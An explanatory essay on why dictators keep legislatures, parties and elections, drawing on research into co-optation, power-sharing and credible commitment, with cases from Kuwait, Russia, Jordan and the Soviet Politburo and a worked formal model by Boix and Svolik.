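# Why dictators keep legislatures, parties and elections

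## Dictatorships that hold elections and keep parliaments

A dictatorship, or autocracy, is a regime whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Some dictators, such as Idi Amin in Uganda and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, banned the legislature and political parties when they seized power and governed with little more than an army and a bureaucracy. Most dictatorships, however, have a parliament and a ruling party, and since the end of the Cold War most have held elections in which more than one party may run. The political scientist Jennifer Gandhi (2008), in *Political Institutions under Dictatorship*, calls these nominally democratic institutions. They have the form of democratic legislatures, parties and elections but give nobody a working procedure for removing the ruler. In Jordan, for example, King Hussein closed and reopened parliament four times, while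 parliament had no comparable power over him.

Dictators seem to have good reasons to do without parliaments and elections. A parliament gives a ruler's critics a place to meet and a claim to be heard, and an election gives the whole population a fixed date on which to disagree with him. *Contested or established?* (2019), which compares the powers of legislatures since 1900, gives the example of Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. In 2016 the opposition in the National Assembly started a referendum to remove him. He shut the assembly down and called for a change to the constitution that would let him bypass it permanently. If a ruler can close a parliament once it threatens him, it is puzzling that nearly all dictators allow one in the first place.

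### How common these institutions are

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in the world at the end of 2025. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg, publishes the report each year, drawing on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. The report divides autocracies into closed and electoral. In a closed autocracy, such as China, Cuba or Saudi Arabia, the chief executive faces no multiparty election. In an electoral autocracy, such as Russia, Egypt or Singapore, he does face one, but the vote is not free and fair, or his opponents lack the freedom of speech and association they would need to win it. The 35 closed autocracies have 28 per cent of the world's population, and the 57 electoral autocracies have 46 per cent.

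Some of these classifications are uncertain. Allowing for measurement error, Nord and colleagues put the number of autocracies between 84 and 105. "Closed" refers only to the top office. Jordan is a closed autocracy because nobody elects the king, but Jordanians vote for a parliament. Some electoral autocracies later become closed, and the number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

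*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023) gives the best summary of how common these institutions are. It uses a different list of dictatorships and reports averages for two periods, 1945 to 1989 and 1990 onwards. Between the two periods, the share with a legislature rose from 78 to 92 per cent, while the share with a ruling party stayed at 68 per cent. The share that had held a multiparty national election within the previous five years rose from a minority to 69 per cent, an increase that needs a separate explanation.

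These percentages record little more than whether an institution exists. A legislature counts if it has at least one chamber, whatever that chamber is allowed to decide, and an election counts even where the authorities constrain the competing parties. Gandhi's data, which cover 1946 to 2002, also show whether rival parties could win seats. Several parties could legally exist in 58 per cent of her cases (a case is one country in one year), but parties other than the regime's own could win seats in only half of those, or just under three in ten of all cases.

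### The two problems of a dictator

A ruler may want different things from a parliament depending on whom he has to fear. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) argues that two conflicts shape the politics of every dictatorship. The first is between the ruler and the large majority he excludes from power, and Svolik calls holding that majority down the problem of authoritarian control. The second is between the ruler and the people who help him govern, which creates the problem of authoritarian power-sharing.

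He illustrates the problem of control with Romania in December 1989. After nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timişoara, and the government called a rally in Bucharest so that Nicolae Ceauşescu could condemn them. The crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest. After a summary military trial, soldiers shot him and his wife.

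The rally also illustrates common knowledge, a fact that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. Most people in the square must already have known that the regime was unpopular. Once the jeering began, they could hear that others thought so too, and could be sure that everyone else had heard it. People who would never protest alone may do so once they know this. Elections and parliamentary sessions regularly bring people together or make their opinions public, which is one reason a cautious ruler might prefer to have neither.

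The problem of power-sharing arises because hardly any dictator controls enough soldiers, money and officials to govern alone. He needs a ruling coalition, which Svolik defines as the people who support a dictator and, jointly with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. Hafez al-Asad of Syria assembled such a coalition from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and Baath Party officials when he was preparing for his son Bashar, an eye doctor with no political career, to succeed him. Coalition members expect a return for their support, and much of it comes as rents, the private benefits of holding power or being close to it. According to Meng and colleagues, a cabinet minister in a dictatorship may receive a high salary, cars, houses, first-class travel, and control over government contracts that he can award to relatives and supporters.

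Allies have removed dictators more often than the public has. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Regime insiders removed the other 205, more than two-thirds. Svolik calls these insider removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one.

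The tally counts how rulers fell, not the threats they faced, and uprisings may be rare partly because rulers work so hard to prevent them. The categories also overlap. In Romania, a crowd rose against Ceauşescu, and he fell when the army stopped obeying him. Still, the numbers rule out the idea that the elite is united and has only popular uprisings to fear.

Rents alone will not keep a coalition together, because allies must also believe that the rents will continue. This creates a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because nobody can punish the ruler for breaking it. A general who puts down a revolt in exchange for a ministry has no court to turn to if the ministry never comes, and once the revolt is over the ruler has less reason to keep his promise. Svolik attributes this problem to two features of all dictatorships. No independent authority can enforce agreements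 among the leading figures, and any of them may resort to violence. Meng and colleagues give the example of Sudan. After the regime changed in 2019, the military promised elections within 39 months, but no institution was strong enough to hold it to its promise, and it was still in power in 2022.

This hurts the ruler too, because allies who expect him to cheat will do less for him, and some will move against him while they still can. He may therefore gain by making it harder for himself to cheat. Meng and colleagues reserve the term power-sharing for deals in which the ruler divides the spoils and also gives the other side some means of hurting him if he takes them back. By their definition, the public-sector jobs that Saudi citizens receive in return for staying out of politics are only a transfer, because the jobs give citizens no leverage over the ruler. Appointing a separate minister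 of defence does share power, because the minister has troops behind him, though he could also use them to overthrow the ruler.

Svolik separates contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to replace them, from established autocrats, who have gathered so much power that their allies no longer can. Stalin after the purges of the 1930s, Mao in his later years and Saddam Hussein were all established autocrats. Such rulers tend to lose office for reasons that have little to do with their inner circle. A foreign army brought down Saddam, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Svolik expects few rulers to become established, because each grab for power risks provoking the allies while they are still strong enough to respond.

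### From window dressing to instruments of rule

For a long time, many scholars and officials thought there was little to explain. Gandhi quotes a US Agency for International Development report on the communist regimes of Eastern Europe and Central Asia, according to which elections "were a sham" and parliaments "had no real power". On this view, dictators kept these institutions just to have something to point to when somebody questioned their democratic credentials. Others, mostly people who worked to promote democracy, were more hopeful. They thought that in a tame parliament, rulers would get used to opposition and the opposition would gradually gain ground.

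Gandhi objects that neither view can explain why dictators differ. Every dictator should have these institutions if they do him no harm and improve his reputation abroad, and none should if they help bring about his downfall. In fact, Amin and Pinochet banned them, King Hussein kept changing his mind, and others, such as Anastasio Somoza in Nicaragua, let several parties into the legislature.

Part of this argument has weakened over time. More than nine in ten dictatorships now have a legislature, so the window-dressing view predicts the existence of parliaments fairly well. It does much worse at explaining what goes on inside them, because legislatures kept only for show would have no need to differ as much as they do. *Contested or established?* counts how many of sixteen powers each legislature holds, including approving treaties, investigating the executive and controlling its own funds,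 and finds that the number varies more among less democratic countries than among democratic ones.

During the 2000s, more scholars came to take legislatures and elections seriously, as students of one-party states had long taken ruling parties. Much of the new work used data on all dictatorships at once. By the end of the decade, Gandhi and Lust-Okar (2009) reported in *Elections Under Authoritarianism* that scholars generally saw elections as a way for dictators to hold on to power. Researchers still dispute whether rulers who have these institutions last longer.

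Scholars have proposed five main functions for these institutions. A ruler can use seats, posts and candidacies to win over people who might otherwise organise against him. He can make his promises to allies credible by giving them a body where they would all learn of a broken promise and could respond together. He can learn from votes and debates where he is disliked and which officials are failing. He can win elections by such a wide margin that potential challengers conclude they have no chance. And he can hold elections to satisfy foreign governments that want to see signs of democracy.

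Different institutions may serve these functions. Gandhi and Lust-Okar suggest that sharing out spoils may matter mainly in legislative elections, which fill many offices and have some turnover that keeps the losers hopeful, while a show of strength makes more sense in elections for the chief executive.

### What an institution does and why it exists

Gandhi and Lust-Okar warn against assuming that a ruler created an institution for the purpose it now serves. Many dictatorships inherited their elections and parliaments at independence from colonial powers, which had set up councils to co-opt and manage their subjects. Others began to hold elections after the Cold War because their leaders wanted international legitimacy and a place among the countries thought to be democratising. Institutions with these different origins may still end up working in much the same way. As elections lost their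 value as proof of democratic intentions, rulers who had introduced them under pressure generally kept them and used them to stay in power.

An institution may last for reasons that have little to do with its origin or its present usefulness. A president who inherits a colonial assembly may keep it because it is a convenient place to reward provincial notables, or he may find it useless but keep it because closing it would cause more trouble than it is worth. The two cases look alike from outside. A ruler's decisions to found, close or reopen a parliament are therefore better evidence of his reasons than the parliament's existence, and King Hussein's four reversals are better evidence than decades of uneventful sessions elsewhere.

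Gandhi and Lust-Okar write that most claims about elections in dictatorships are based on Mexico, China and Egypt, and to a lesser extent on Jordan, Taiwan and Vietnam. They point out that some of these cases are unusual. Under the long rule of the Institutional Revolutionary Party, Mexico's presidents respected their term limits and left office every six years. China holds local elections but no national ones.

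## Giving opponents seats and favours

Co-optation means winning over possible opponents by giving them benefits or limited influence inside the regime. Tavana and York (2025), in *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, call it the most prominent explanation for why dictators set up legislatures. In a typical case, an opposition leader would accept the chair of a parliamentary committee, with its salary and contacts, and in return keep his followers from protesting.

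Co-optation goes further than bribery, which buys a single act. The committee chairman keeps the benefits of his post as long as he behaves, and the post may give him some say over policy. Repression has the same goal but works by making opposition dangerous. A ruler can dissolve a parliament or declare a state of emergency, but Tavana and York point out that this may threaten him at home and abroad, and may discourage opponents from taking part in parliament. Co-optation also falls short of power-sharing as Meng and colleagues define it, because the chairman may have no way to punish a ruler who takes his post away.

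### A place to bargain

Gandhi developed the argument with Adam Przeworski in two articles, published in 2006 and 2007, and set it out at length in her book. In her account, every dictator must stop others from overthrowing him and get people to work, invest and obey. Even a ruler who wants only wealth needs this cooperation, because he can take more from a prosperous and orderly country. Outsiders can therefore put pressure on him by threatening to rebel or refusing to cooperate, and he responds with concessions.

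A dictator can offer his opponents a share of the rents. Gandhi objects that scholars often stop there, as if every opponent wanted money, when many also want different policies. Trade unionists, for example, may want the right to organise. Policy concessions are harder to arrange than payments because each side has to find out what the other would accept, and they need somewhere to negotiate. In a legislature, opponents can state their demands to the regime directly, and the ruler can give way on some of them without looking weak. If he gave way to a street protest, other groups might decide to protest too. Opponents will take part only if they get real influence over some decisions, even if only in a narrow area.

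Rulers need a legislature most when they face a united, broad-based opposition and depend on their citizens' work and capital. They have little reason to concede anything when their opponents are weak and divided and their income comes from abroad, for example from selling oil. Gandhi's formal model predicts that more parties will sit in the legislature where the opposition is stronger and where the ruler needs more cooperation. Her statistical analysis of dictatorships between 1946 and 2002 supports the prediction. She gives the example of General Guillermo Rodríguez Lara, who misjudged his needs and led a military government in Ecuador in the 1970s with too few institutions to manage the opposition he faced.

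If legislatures produce policy concessions, dictatorships that have them should govern differently. Gandhi finds that dictatorships with legislatures allow more freedom of speech, give workers more freedom to organise and spend less on the military. The results for social spending are mixed, probably because citizens disagree about who should receive the money. Her argument also implies that rulers with legislatures should not stay in power much longer than the others, since each ruler chooses the arrangement that suits his situation. She finds no significant difference in time in power among 558 dictators, but this is weak support because the result would be the same if legislatures had no effect.

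Tavana and York criticise Gandhi and Przeworski for treating the presence of political parties in a legislature as evidence that the ruler had co-opted them. A party can win seats and go on opposing the ruler, so a proper test of co-optation has to be based on what opponents do once they hold seats.

### Competing for access to the state

In many dictatorships a deputy has little influence over policy, and voters know it. Gandhi and Lust-Okar describe most elections in such countries as "competitive clientelism", an idea Lust-Okar developed in earlier work on Jordan. Where the law is weak and government is opaque, a citizen who wants a job, a licence or a repaired road needs someone who knows the right officials. Candidates compete to fill this role, and voters choose the one who seems able to help.

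Giving deputies favours for their districts helps the ruler largely regardless of the deputies' own loyalty. A voter who dislikes the regime still has a reason to vote for a candidate on good terms with it, because an outspoken critic will get nothing for the district. Voters may well vote out a deputy who fails them, but they tend to replace him with someone else close to those in power.

Candidates also want seats for personal gain. In Egypt under Hosni Mubarak, who was president from 1981 to 2011, businessmen spent their own money to get into a parliament that decided little. Lisa Blaydes, a political scientist who studied these elections, attributes this to the benefits of a seat, including business opportunities and immunity from prosecution. The election worked rather like an auction in which the bidders paid the voters. Mubarak could reward wealthy supporters with access and protection,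 while the supporters paid for the campaigns. The financial gains of some deputies in China suggest that seats can be profitable even where ordinary voters do not choose who gets them.

### Admitting some opponents and excluding others

Lust-Okar's work on Jordan and Morocco also shows how a ruler can use parliament to split his opponents. He decides which parties may legally compete. Those he admits can win posts and some influence, while those he bans do not have these benefits to lose. An admitted party that joins a banned one in a protest therefore risks its position, and the banned party may gain more if the protest succeeds. Lust-Okar calls this arrangement a divided structure of contestation. The admitted parties may also quarrel among themselves over whether to run, form an alliance or accept the result.

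Russia is a good place to test this, because it has many regional parliaments under one national regime. Reuter and Robertson (2015), in *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, collected data on who held leadership positions in 83 regional legislatures and compared them with two new datasets on opposition protest. They conclude that giving such positions to opposition leaders reduces protest, because the leaders demobilise their supporters in return for access to spoils. In Gandhi's account, people have less reason to protest because they get some of the policies they want, whereas in Reuter and Robertson's the leaders benefit and their followers may get nothing.

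Part of the link may exist because regional authorities give posts to leaders who were already quiet. Research on who gets these posts has not settled the question. Gorokhov (2025) reports in *Co-Optation of the Opposition in Regional Elections in Russia* that studies of what influences co-optation contradict one another.

A party that holds posts may still oppose the regime. Russia's Communist Party is the second-largest in the national parliament, the State Duma. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2025), a German political foundation, it holds 57 of the 450 seats and sits in every regional assembly except one. Yet in 2018 nearly all its Duma deputies voted against raising the pension age, and the party helped to organise mass protests.

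Before the Duma election of September 2026, the authorities both offered the Communists seats and put pressure on them. Meduza's *Gerrymandering à la russe* (2026) reports that the Kremlin pressed the party to drop its strongest candidates but agreed to let it have districts for two established politicians, in Omsk and Samara. The Kremlin also had the party nominate a cosmonaut in Irkutsk who had no previous connection with the region or the Communists. In the Altai region, the party won 31 per cent in 2021, against 33 per cent for the ruling party, United Russia. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Clamps Down on Communists Ahead of State Duma Elections* (2026) reports that the authorities have since abolished the district where a local Communist leader won her seat. Ora John Reuter, one of the two researchers who studied the regional legislatures, told the newspaper that the Kremlin does not want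 any of the permitted opposition parties to become a rallying point for protest votes.

The Kremlin, like any ruler who co-opts an opposition party, gains from rewarding it only while discontented people follow it, because otherwise its leaders have no protests to call off. If the ruler weakens the party too much, those people may look for leaders outside parliament, but if he leaves it strong, it may beat him. Some of the Communists' young deputies and consultants told Meduza that they were frustrated with the party's choice of candidates.

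Kavasoglu, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, writes that rulers of electoral autocracies often seek the cooperation of selected opposition leaders by offering them patronage and limited policy concessions. This claim draws partly on work by Arriola, DeVaro and Meng (2021) on opposition politicians whom African rulers brought into their cabinets.

Such offers do not always work. *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* (Buckles, 2017) starts from the fact that dictators control only some opposition parties. Elections may even increase protest. According to *The Ballot and the Street* (2014), opposition parties in electoral autocracies have to compete for office while also fighting unfair rules, so they look for allies outside party politics who can bring people out to protest. This is compatible with Reuter and Robertson's finding, which concerns leaders who already hold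 posts, because a party may need protest to win seats and lose interest in it once its leaders have them.

### Rents and policy in Kuwait's parliament

Co-optation is hard to observe because neither side announces the deal. Tavana and York addressed this problem in Kuwait by using ministers' votes in parliament to measure what the regime wants. Ministers vote alongside 50 elected deputies, but the emir, the hereditary ruler, appoints them and can dismiss them at any time. In 2,693 final votes between 1963 and 2016, ministers split only five times, all in 1963.

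Tavana and York recorded how every deputy voted on 3,337 laws and found that deputies voted with the ministers 92 per cent of the time. Parliament nevertheless passed 26 laws against the ministers' wishes, many of them on welfare or social spending. These figures probably understate how much deputies opposed the ministers, because the records cover only laws that passed, and the speaker seldom puts a bill to a final vote if he expects it to fail.

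A study of Kuwait's parliament used oil revenue to measure the effect of rents. Oil brought in 91 per cent of government revenue on average between 1993 and 2015. When oil revenue rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), deputies became 2.3 percentage points more likely to vote with the ministers. To measure policy concessions, the study used cabinet posts, since ministers draft most laws. Kuwait has no formal parties, but it has organised Islamist and liberal groups, and each additional minister from a deputy's own group raised his support for the regime by 1.6 points. Deputies already voted with the regime 92 per cent of the time, so these effects are out of a possible gain of only eight points.

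Both measures are indirect evidence of deals. High oil prices might make deputies more agreeable simply because the country is doing well. Tavana and York try to rule this out by controlling for inflation, which is only a rough guide to prosperity. Their evidence on cabinet posts is stronger because they could test another explanation, that a friendly minister merely rallies his group's votes. Deputies were no more cooperative when such a minister was present for the vote, but they were 5.3 points more cooperative when his ministry dealt with the subject of the bill. This suggests that he had already shaped the bill to suit them. In 1996, for example, Islamist groups worked with the cabinet to pass a law ending co-education at Kuwait University, a change the government had repeatedly resisted.

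Money does not satisfy every opponent, as Gandhi argued. Deputies who belonged to an ideological group responded less than half as strongly to oil revenue as other deputies did. The emir seems to have acted on this, because cabinets tended to include more members of ideological groups when parliament had more of them, although no law required it.

Kuwait only partly fits Gandhi's claim about which rulers need institutions. A ruler with so much oil money should have little use for a parliament, yet scholars of the region regard Kuwait's as the strongest among the Gulf monarchies. Its strength owes much to the variety of organised groups in Kuwaiti society. Gandhi does expect a strong opposition to push a ruler towards a parliament, and in Kuwait the opposition's strength seems to have mattered more than the oil.

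### Paying people without a parliament

The hardest objection to the co-optation argument is that a ruler could secretly pay party leaders without holding elections or running a parliament, and so avoid giving his critics a platform. The Kuwaiti evidence counters this for opponents who want policies, since cash is of little use to them. For those who mainly want money, there are three possible answers.

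One advantage of a seat over a secret payment is that it is public. An opposition leader who takes secret payments can go on denouncing the ruler without his followers knowing about the money. If he takes a post, they can see that he has come to terms with the regime, and other opponents can see what cooperation earns. In Kuwait, some ideological groups censured members who joined the cabinet. Secret payments can also do more damage if they are discovered. In 2011 Kuwaitis learned that millions of dollars had gone into two deputies' bank accounts, and the outrage contributed to the dissolution of parliament.

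Elections also let the ruler reward different people in turn. He cannot pay everyone who might cause trouble, and he makes an enemy each time he stops paying someone. A deputy who loses an election can blame the voters or his own campaign rather than the ruler, and can run again.

Finally, voters help the ruler decide whom to reward. He may not know which local notables have a real following, and any of them could exaggerate it. Regular elections make them prove it repeatedly, at their own expense. Gandhi and Lust-Okar write that members of the elite may see elections as a fairer way to share out the spoils than appointment by the ruler, because each candidate's success depends on his own efforts to persuade or buy voters.

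The last answer is the strongest, because a ruler could make public appointments to an advisory council and rotate its members without an election. But it explains why he would hold elections but not why he would let the winners make laws. In 2020, 55 of 87 autocracies always required parliament's approval for new laws, so their rulers had to win votes they would not otherwise need. Gandhi's argument accounts for this better, since opponents who want to influence policy have no reason to join a body that decides nothing. Neither argument explains why opponents would expect their influence to last when a ruler can suspend parliament, as the emir of Kuwait did in 2024.

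## Making a ruler's promises to his allies credible

When the emir of Kuwait suspended parliament, his opponents lost their seats. A ruler's allies risk more, because they usually have to do their part before he does his, and no court will make him keep his word. An ally he cheats can withdraw support or back someone else, but doing so alone won't achieve much. A council or parliament has no soldiers of its own, so it can help allies only by changing what they know or what they can do together.

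### The ruler's court

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson imagines an island whose ruler collects a steady income. Challengers arrive at unpredictable times, and the ruler must defeat each in battle. He needs captains, who fight only if they expect him to pay them afterwards, but once the battle is over he would rather keep the money.

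Myerson calls a leader absolute if he deals with each captain separately and the captains cannot talk to one another. When such a leader cheats one captain, only that captain deserts, and the others fight on without knowing that their side is weaker.

This limits how many captains an absolute leader can recruit. Captains are paid only if their side wins, so they will fight for less when victory is more likely. Suppose a leader's chance of winning equals his share of all the captains on the field, which is a simple case of Myerson's formula. If he goes from ten captains to twenty against a rival's ten, his chance rises from a half to two-thirds, and each captain would fight for three-quarters of the former wage. But no captain can see whether the leader has quietly stopped paying some of the others, so none will accept the lower wage. Myerson proves that an absolute leader would always gain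 if he could commit himself to more captains than he can credibly keep.

A court solves the problem by bringing the captains together regularly. If the leader cheats one of them, the others hear the complaint or notice that someone is missing. Nobody will fight for him if one such complaint convinces them all that he will cheat them too, and he can then enjoy the island's whole income only until the next challenger lands. He therefore pays everyone as long as the share he has left is worth more to him than that brief windfall. Myerson opens with a passage from Shakespeare's *Richard II*, in which the king is warned that he will lose "a thousand well-disposed hearts" if he seizes Hereford's inheritance. The seizure would take nothing from the other nobles, but it would show them how he treats people who trust him.

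The threat of desertion may not stop a ruler from breaking his promises, because his captains will abandon him for cheating one of them only if each expects the others to do so too. A captain who sees a colleague ruined may keep quiet, particularly if he stands to gain the colleague's estates.

### Allies who cannot see the accounts

Because of this weakness, Boix and Svolik use a different model in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. They doubt that shared expectations can decide whether people risk their lives in a rebellion, and look instead at how power is divided and what each side offers. Unlike Myerson's captains, the allies in their model do not know how much there is to share. The formulas below come from the 2009 version of the paper, which preceded a 2013 journal article.

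All the power in the country adds up to 1. The ruler holds a share λ (lambda), and local notables, each with little national influence, hold the rest. He needs a coalition holding a share κ (kappa) to stay in office. He recruits just enough notables to make up the difference, so his allies hold μ = κ − λ (mu). He promises them a share β (beta) of the benefits of ruling for each unit of power they hold, for a total share of μβ. The benefits are 1 in good times, which occur with probability π (pi), and 0 in a crisis.

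Only the ruler knows whether there is a crisis. If his allies receive nothing, they cannot tell whether a crisis is the reason or he is keeping everything for himself. They can punish him only by rebelling in favour of a challenger. To deter him from cheating, they must therefore consider rebelling whenever he pays them nothing, even if he is telling the truth.

A rebellion does not need all the allies. The notables outside the coalition hold 1 − κ, and a new coalition without the ruler needs κ, so it has to win over allies with a combined share of 2κ − 1. As a fraction of the ruler's allies, written ρ* (rho star), this is

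ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

The challenger offers each ally a benefit θ (theta). An ally who joins a failed rebellion suffers a punishment r, while one who stays loyal receives nothing if the rebellion succeeds. If everyone knew θ exactly, a rebellion could succeed or fail at the same θ, depending only on what the allies expected of one another. Boix and Svolik avoid this by assuming that each ally hears a slightly different version of the offer, with an error of at most ε (epsilon). They show that there is then only one equilibrium, in which an ally rebels if the offer he hears is above ρ*(r + b), where b is what the ruler pays him. The ruler can discourage rebellion by paying more or punishing more harshly, and each can substitute for the other.

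The ruler does not know the offer in advance. He considers every value from 1 − σ to 1 + σ (sigma) equally likely. If he cheats, b is 0, and a rebellion succeeds when θ is above ρ*r, apart from a tiny correction for ε. The probability of this is φ (phi):

φ = (1 + σ − ρ*r) / 2σ.

Cheating gives the ruler an extra μβ now, but with probability φ he loses everything later. Whether he cheats depends on his discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that measures his patience. At δ = 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit today.

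Boix and Svolik then give the allies an institution that shows them how large the benefits are. It could be a regular review of government revenue and spending, or a council that the ruler must consult on major policies. The allies now need to consider rebelling only when he has actually cheated. He keeps his promise if

δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + πφ(1 − μβ)].

Without the institution, the condition is δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + φ(π − μβ)], which always requires a more patient ruler. The institution therefore leads some rulers to keep their word when they would otherwise cheat.

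### A worked example

If a ruler needs six-tenths of all power (κ = 0.6), the notables outside his coalition hold 0.4, and rebels must win over allies holding another 0.2. When the ruler's own share of power, λ, is 0.2, his allies hold 0.4, and half of them must defect. At λ = 0.35 the allies hold only 0.25, and four-fifths of them must defect. At λ = 0.4, the upper limit of the model, all of them must defect.

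Suppose good times come in four periods out of five (π = 0.8), σ = 1, and ε is negligible. The first case is a generous ruler with λ = 0.2, who pays his allies well and punishes failed rebels lightly (β = 1, r = 1). If he cheats, a rebellion succeeds with probability 0.75. He keeps his promise if his δ is at least 0.53 with an institution, or 0.57 without one.

That difference is small. He gains far more from avoiding rebellions that he did nothing to provoke. Without an institution, a crisis comes in one period out of five, the allies suspect him and rebel, and the rebellion succeeds three times out of four. An honest ruler has a 15 per cent chance of falling in each period and only about one chance in five of lasting ten periods. If his δ is 0.9, holding office is worth 2.0 to him without the institution and 4.8 with it, where 1 is the whole benefit of a single good period. A selfish ruler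 might therefore open his accounts to people who could overthrow him.

A stronger ruler may be more or less likely to cheat. A rebellion against him needs more of his allies to succeed, but he also has fewer allies to pay, so he gains less by cheating them. Boix and Svolik state in their main text that the patience needed rises with λ, but they concede in a footnote that the effect is ambiguous. The table compares the generous ruler with a harsh one, who pays little and punishes severely (β = 0.2, r = 1.8). Both have an institution.

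| Ruler's share of power (λ) | Fraction of allies a rebellion needs | Patience needed, generous ruler | Patience needed, harsh ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | one half | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | two-thirds | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.35 | four-fifths | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | all | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The generous ruler becomes easier to trust as he grows stronger, because his payments to his allies fall from 0.4 to 0.2 while a rebellion against him would still succeed half the time. The harsh ruler's payments are already small, so he saves little as his coalition shrinks, while the chance of a successful rebellion falls from 55 to 10 per cent. He needs hardly any more patience to make his promises credible until λ passes 0.3, and then he needs twice as much.

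Above λ = 0.4 the ambiguity disappears. The notables then hold less than 0.6 between them, so no coalition can govern without the ruler, even if all his allies desert him. He may still need some of them, but they cannot punish him, and no amount of patience will make him share. The same happens if r is so high that no offer could make the risk worth taking. AI could in principle raise either λ or r.

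Boix and Svolik's model assumes that the institution reveals the benefits completely and that the allies notice if the ruler bypasses it. A real ruler can doctor the accounts or move money out of the budget, but Boix and Svolik expect the argument to hold even if the institution reveals the benefits only imperfectly. The argument fits a small council of powerful people better than a parliament of several hundred members, most of whom the ruler could replace without much risk.

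### The Politburo before, under and after Stalin

Boix and Svolik compare the model with data on legislatures and with the histories of Mexico's ruling party and the Soviet Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party and made the main political decisions. The Politburo is a good test because its formal rules changed little under Stalin, while the balance of power among its members changed greatly.

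From 1919 until the purges of 1936 to 1938, Politburo members discussed and decided the main questions in that body and generally followed its rules on membership, agenda and procedure. By the time of the purges, Stalin had become too strong for his colleagues to remove. The rules remained on paper, but he made decisions with a group of four to eight people whom he picked and dropped as he liked. He set the time, place and agenda of their meetings, which were often late at night, and nobody kept a record.

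Two events then shifted power away from Stalin for reasons outside the usual struggle for position. During the Second World War, he had to let his associates run large parts of the government with some independence. As soon as the war ended, he attacked them personally, one after another, to restore his earlier dominance. Then his health declined, and between 1950 and 1952 he was away from Moscow more often. His associates kept meeting formally without him as the Bureau of the Presidium of the Council of Ministers, which had committees, fixed membership and written agendas. It met 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952.

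After Stalin died in 1953, his successors built on these habits and revived collective leadership in the Politburo. In 1957 several members suspected that Khrushchev was preparing to get rid of them and tried to unseat him. They failed, but insiders removed him in 1964.

This sequence supports the claim that the effect of rules depends on the balance of power, because almost the same rules led to collective decisions in one period and one-man rule in another. The war and Stalin's illness are the most useful evidence. In other years, historians partly infer Stalin's power from how freely he ignored his colleagues, so using that power to explain his behaviour would be circular.

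Soviet history gives less support to the claim that institutions help allies hold a ruler to his word. The Politburo was working normally while Stalin gathered the power that made it irrelevant, and its members did not stop him. In the model, an institution lets a deal survive a moderate shift of power but not an extreme one, and the shift toward Stalin may have become extreme before his colleagues acted. The meetings of 1950 to 1952 show that people of roughly equal standing will set up rules among themselves, but not that those rules restrained Stalin, who could still destroy any of the participants.

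### Sharing spoils without sharing power

Boix and Svolik define power-sharing as an agreement about who gets which benefits. Meng and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a ruler shares only spoils unless his allies also gain some means of hurting him if he breaks the agreement. In Jordan, King Hussein gave the Muslim Brotherhood some influence over education and religion, and the group stopped denouncing the regime on the streets and took its demands to parliament instead. Under the stricter definition, whether Hussein shared power depends on whether the Brotherhood could have hurt him if he had taken that influence away.

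The selectorate model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a well-known formal theory, is also about spoils. In it, a ruler and a challenger bid for supporters with private and public goods, and whoever assembles a winning coalition governs until the next round. Supporters receive benefits in each round but gain nothing that would stop the ruler from dropping them in the next.

One way to enforce a deal is to make it hard to reverse. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Parliament granted the Crown money for a year at a time, and the previous budget did not carry over if it granted nothing, so a king who broke with Parliament soon ran out of money. A court can also enforce a deal if the ruler cannot easily ignore it. The Democratic Party ran the states of the American South from the 1890s to the 1960s much as dictators run countries, but unlike a national dictator, it was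 subject to a higher court, the US Supreme Court, which struck down its whites-only primaries in 1944.

Meng and colleagues call the resulting problem a Catch-22. A ruler can try to win his allies' trust by promising them influence through a parliament or a court, but if these bodies are weak, he can easily close them or fill them with his own people. The allies know this, so if they already distrust him, they have little reason to believe the promise. In a model by Robert Powell, a ruler may offer a challenger a permanent share of the budget and then secretly work to keep the offer from taking effect. If the challenger thinks the sabotage is likely to succeed, he rejects the offer, even though both sides might have preferred it to a fight.

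A ruler may also be reluctant to create strong institutions. If a small concession gives others some control over the agenda, they can use it to obtain more, and he may end up giving away far more than he intended. Foreseeing this, he may refuse to make the first concession.

### Allies who can defend themselves can also attack

Where institutions are weak, a deal can still hold if the ruler's allies or opponents can use force. Meng and colleagues count Myerson's court as an example. Its members punish a ruler who cheats by refusing to fight for him, and the court only helps them act together. More directly, a ruler may let former rebels keep their weapons, as Iraqi governments did in their autonomy agreements with the Kurds, whose Peshmerga militia made it risky for Baghdad to break its promises.

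Allies who have the weapons to defend a deal can also use them to attack the ruler, which Meng and colleagues call the threat-enhancing effect. When Baghdad was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the Kurds used the government and army they already had to become independent in practice. In Chad, a 1979 peace agreement divided the presidency, vice-presidency and defence ministry among the three main warring parties and called for them to merge their armies. Before the armies merged, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and he won in 1982 (Paine 2024, *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*).

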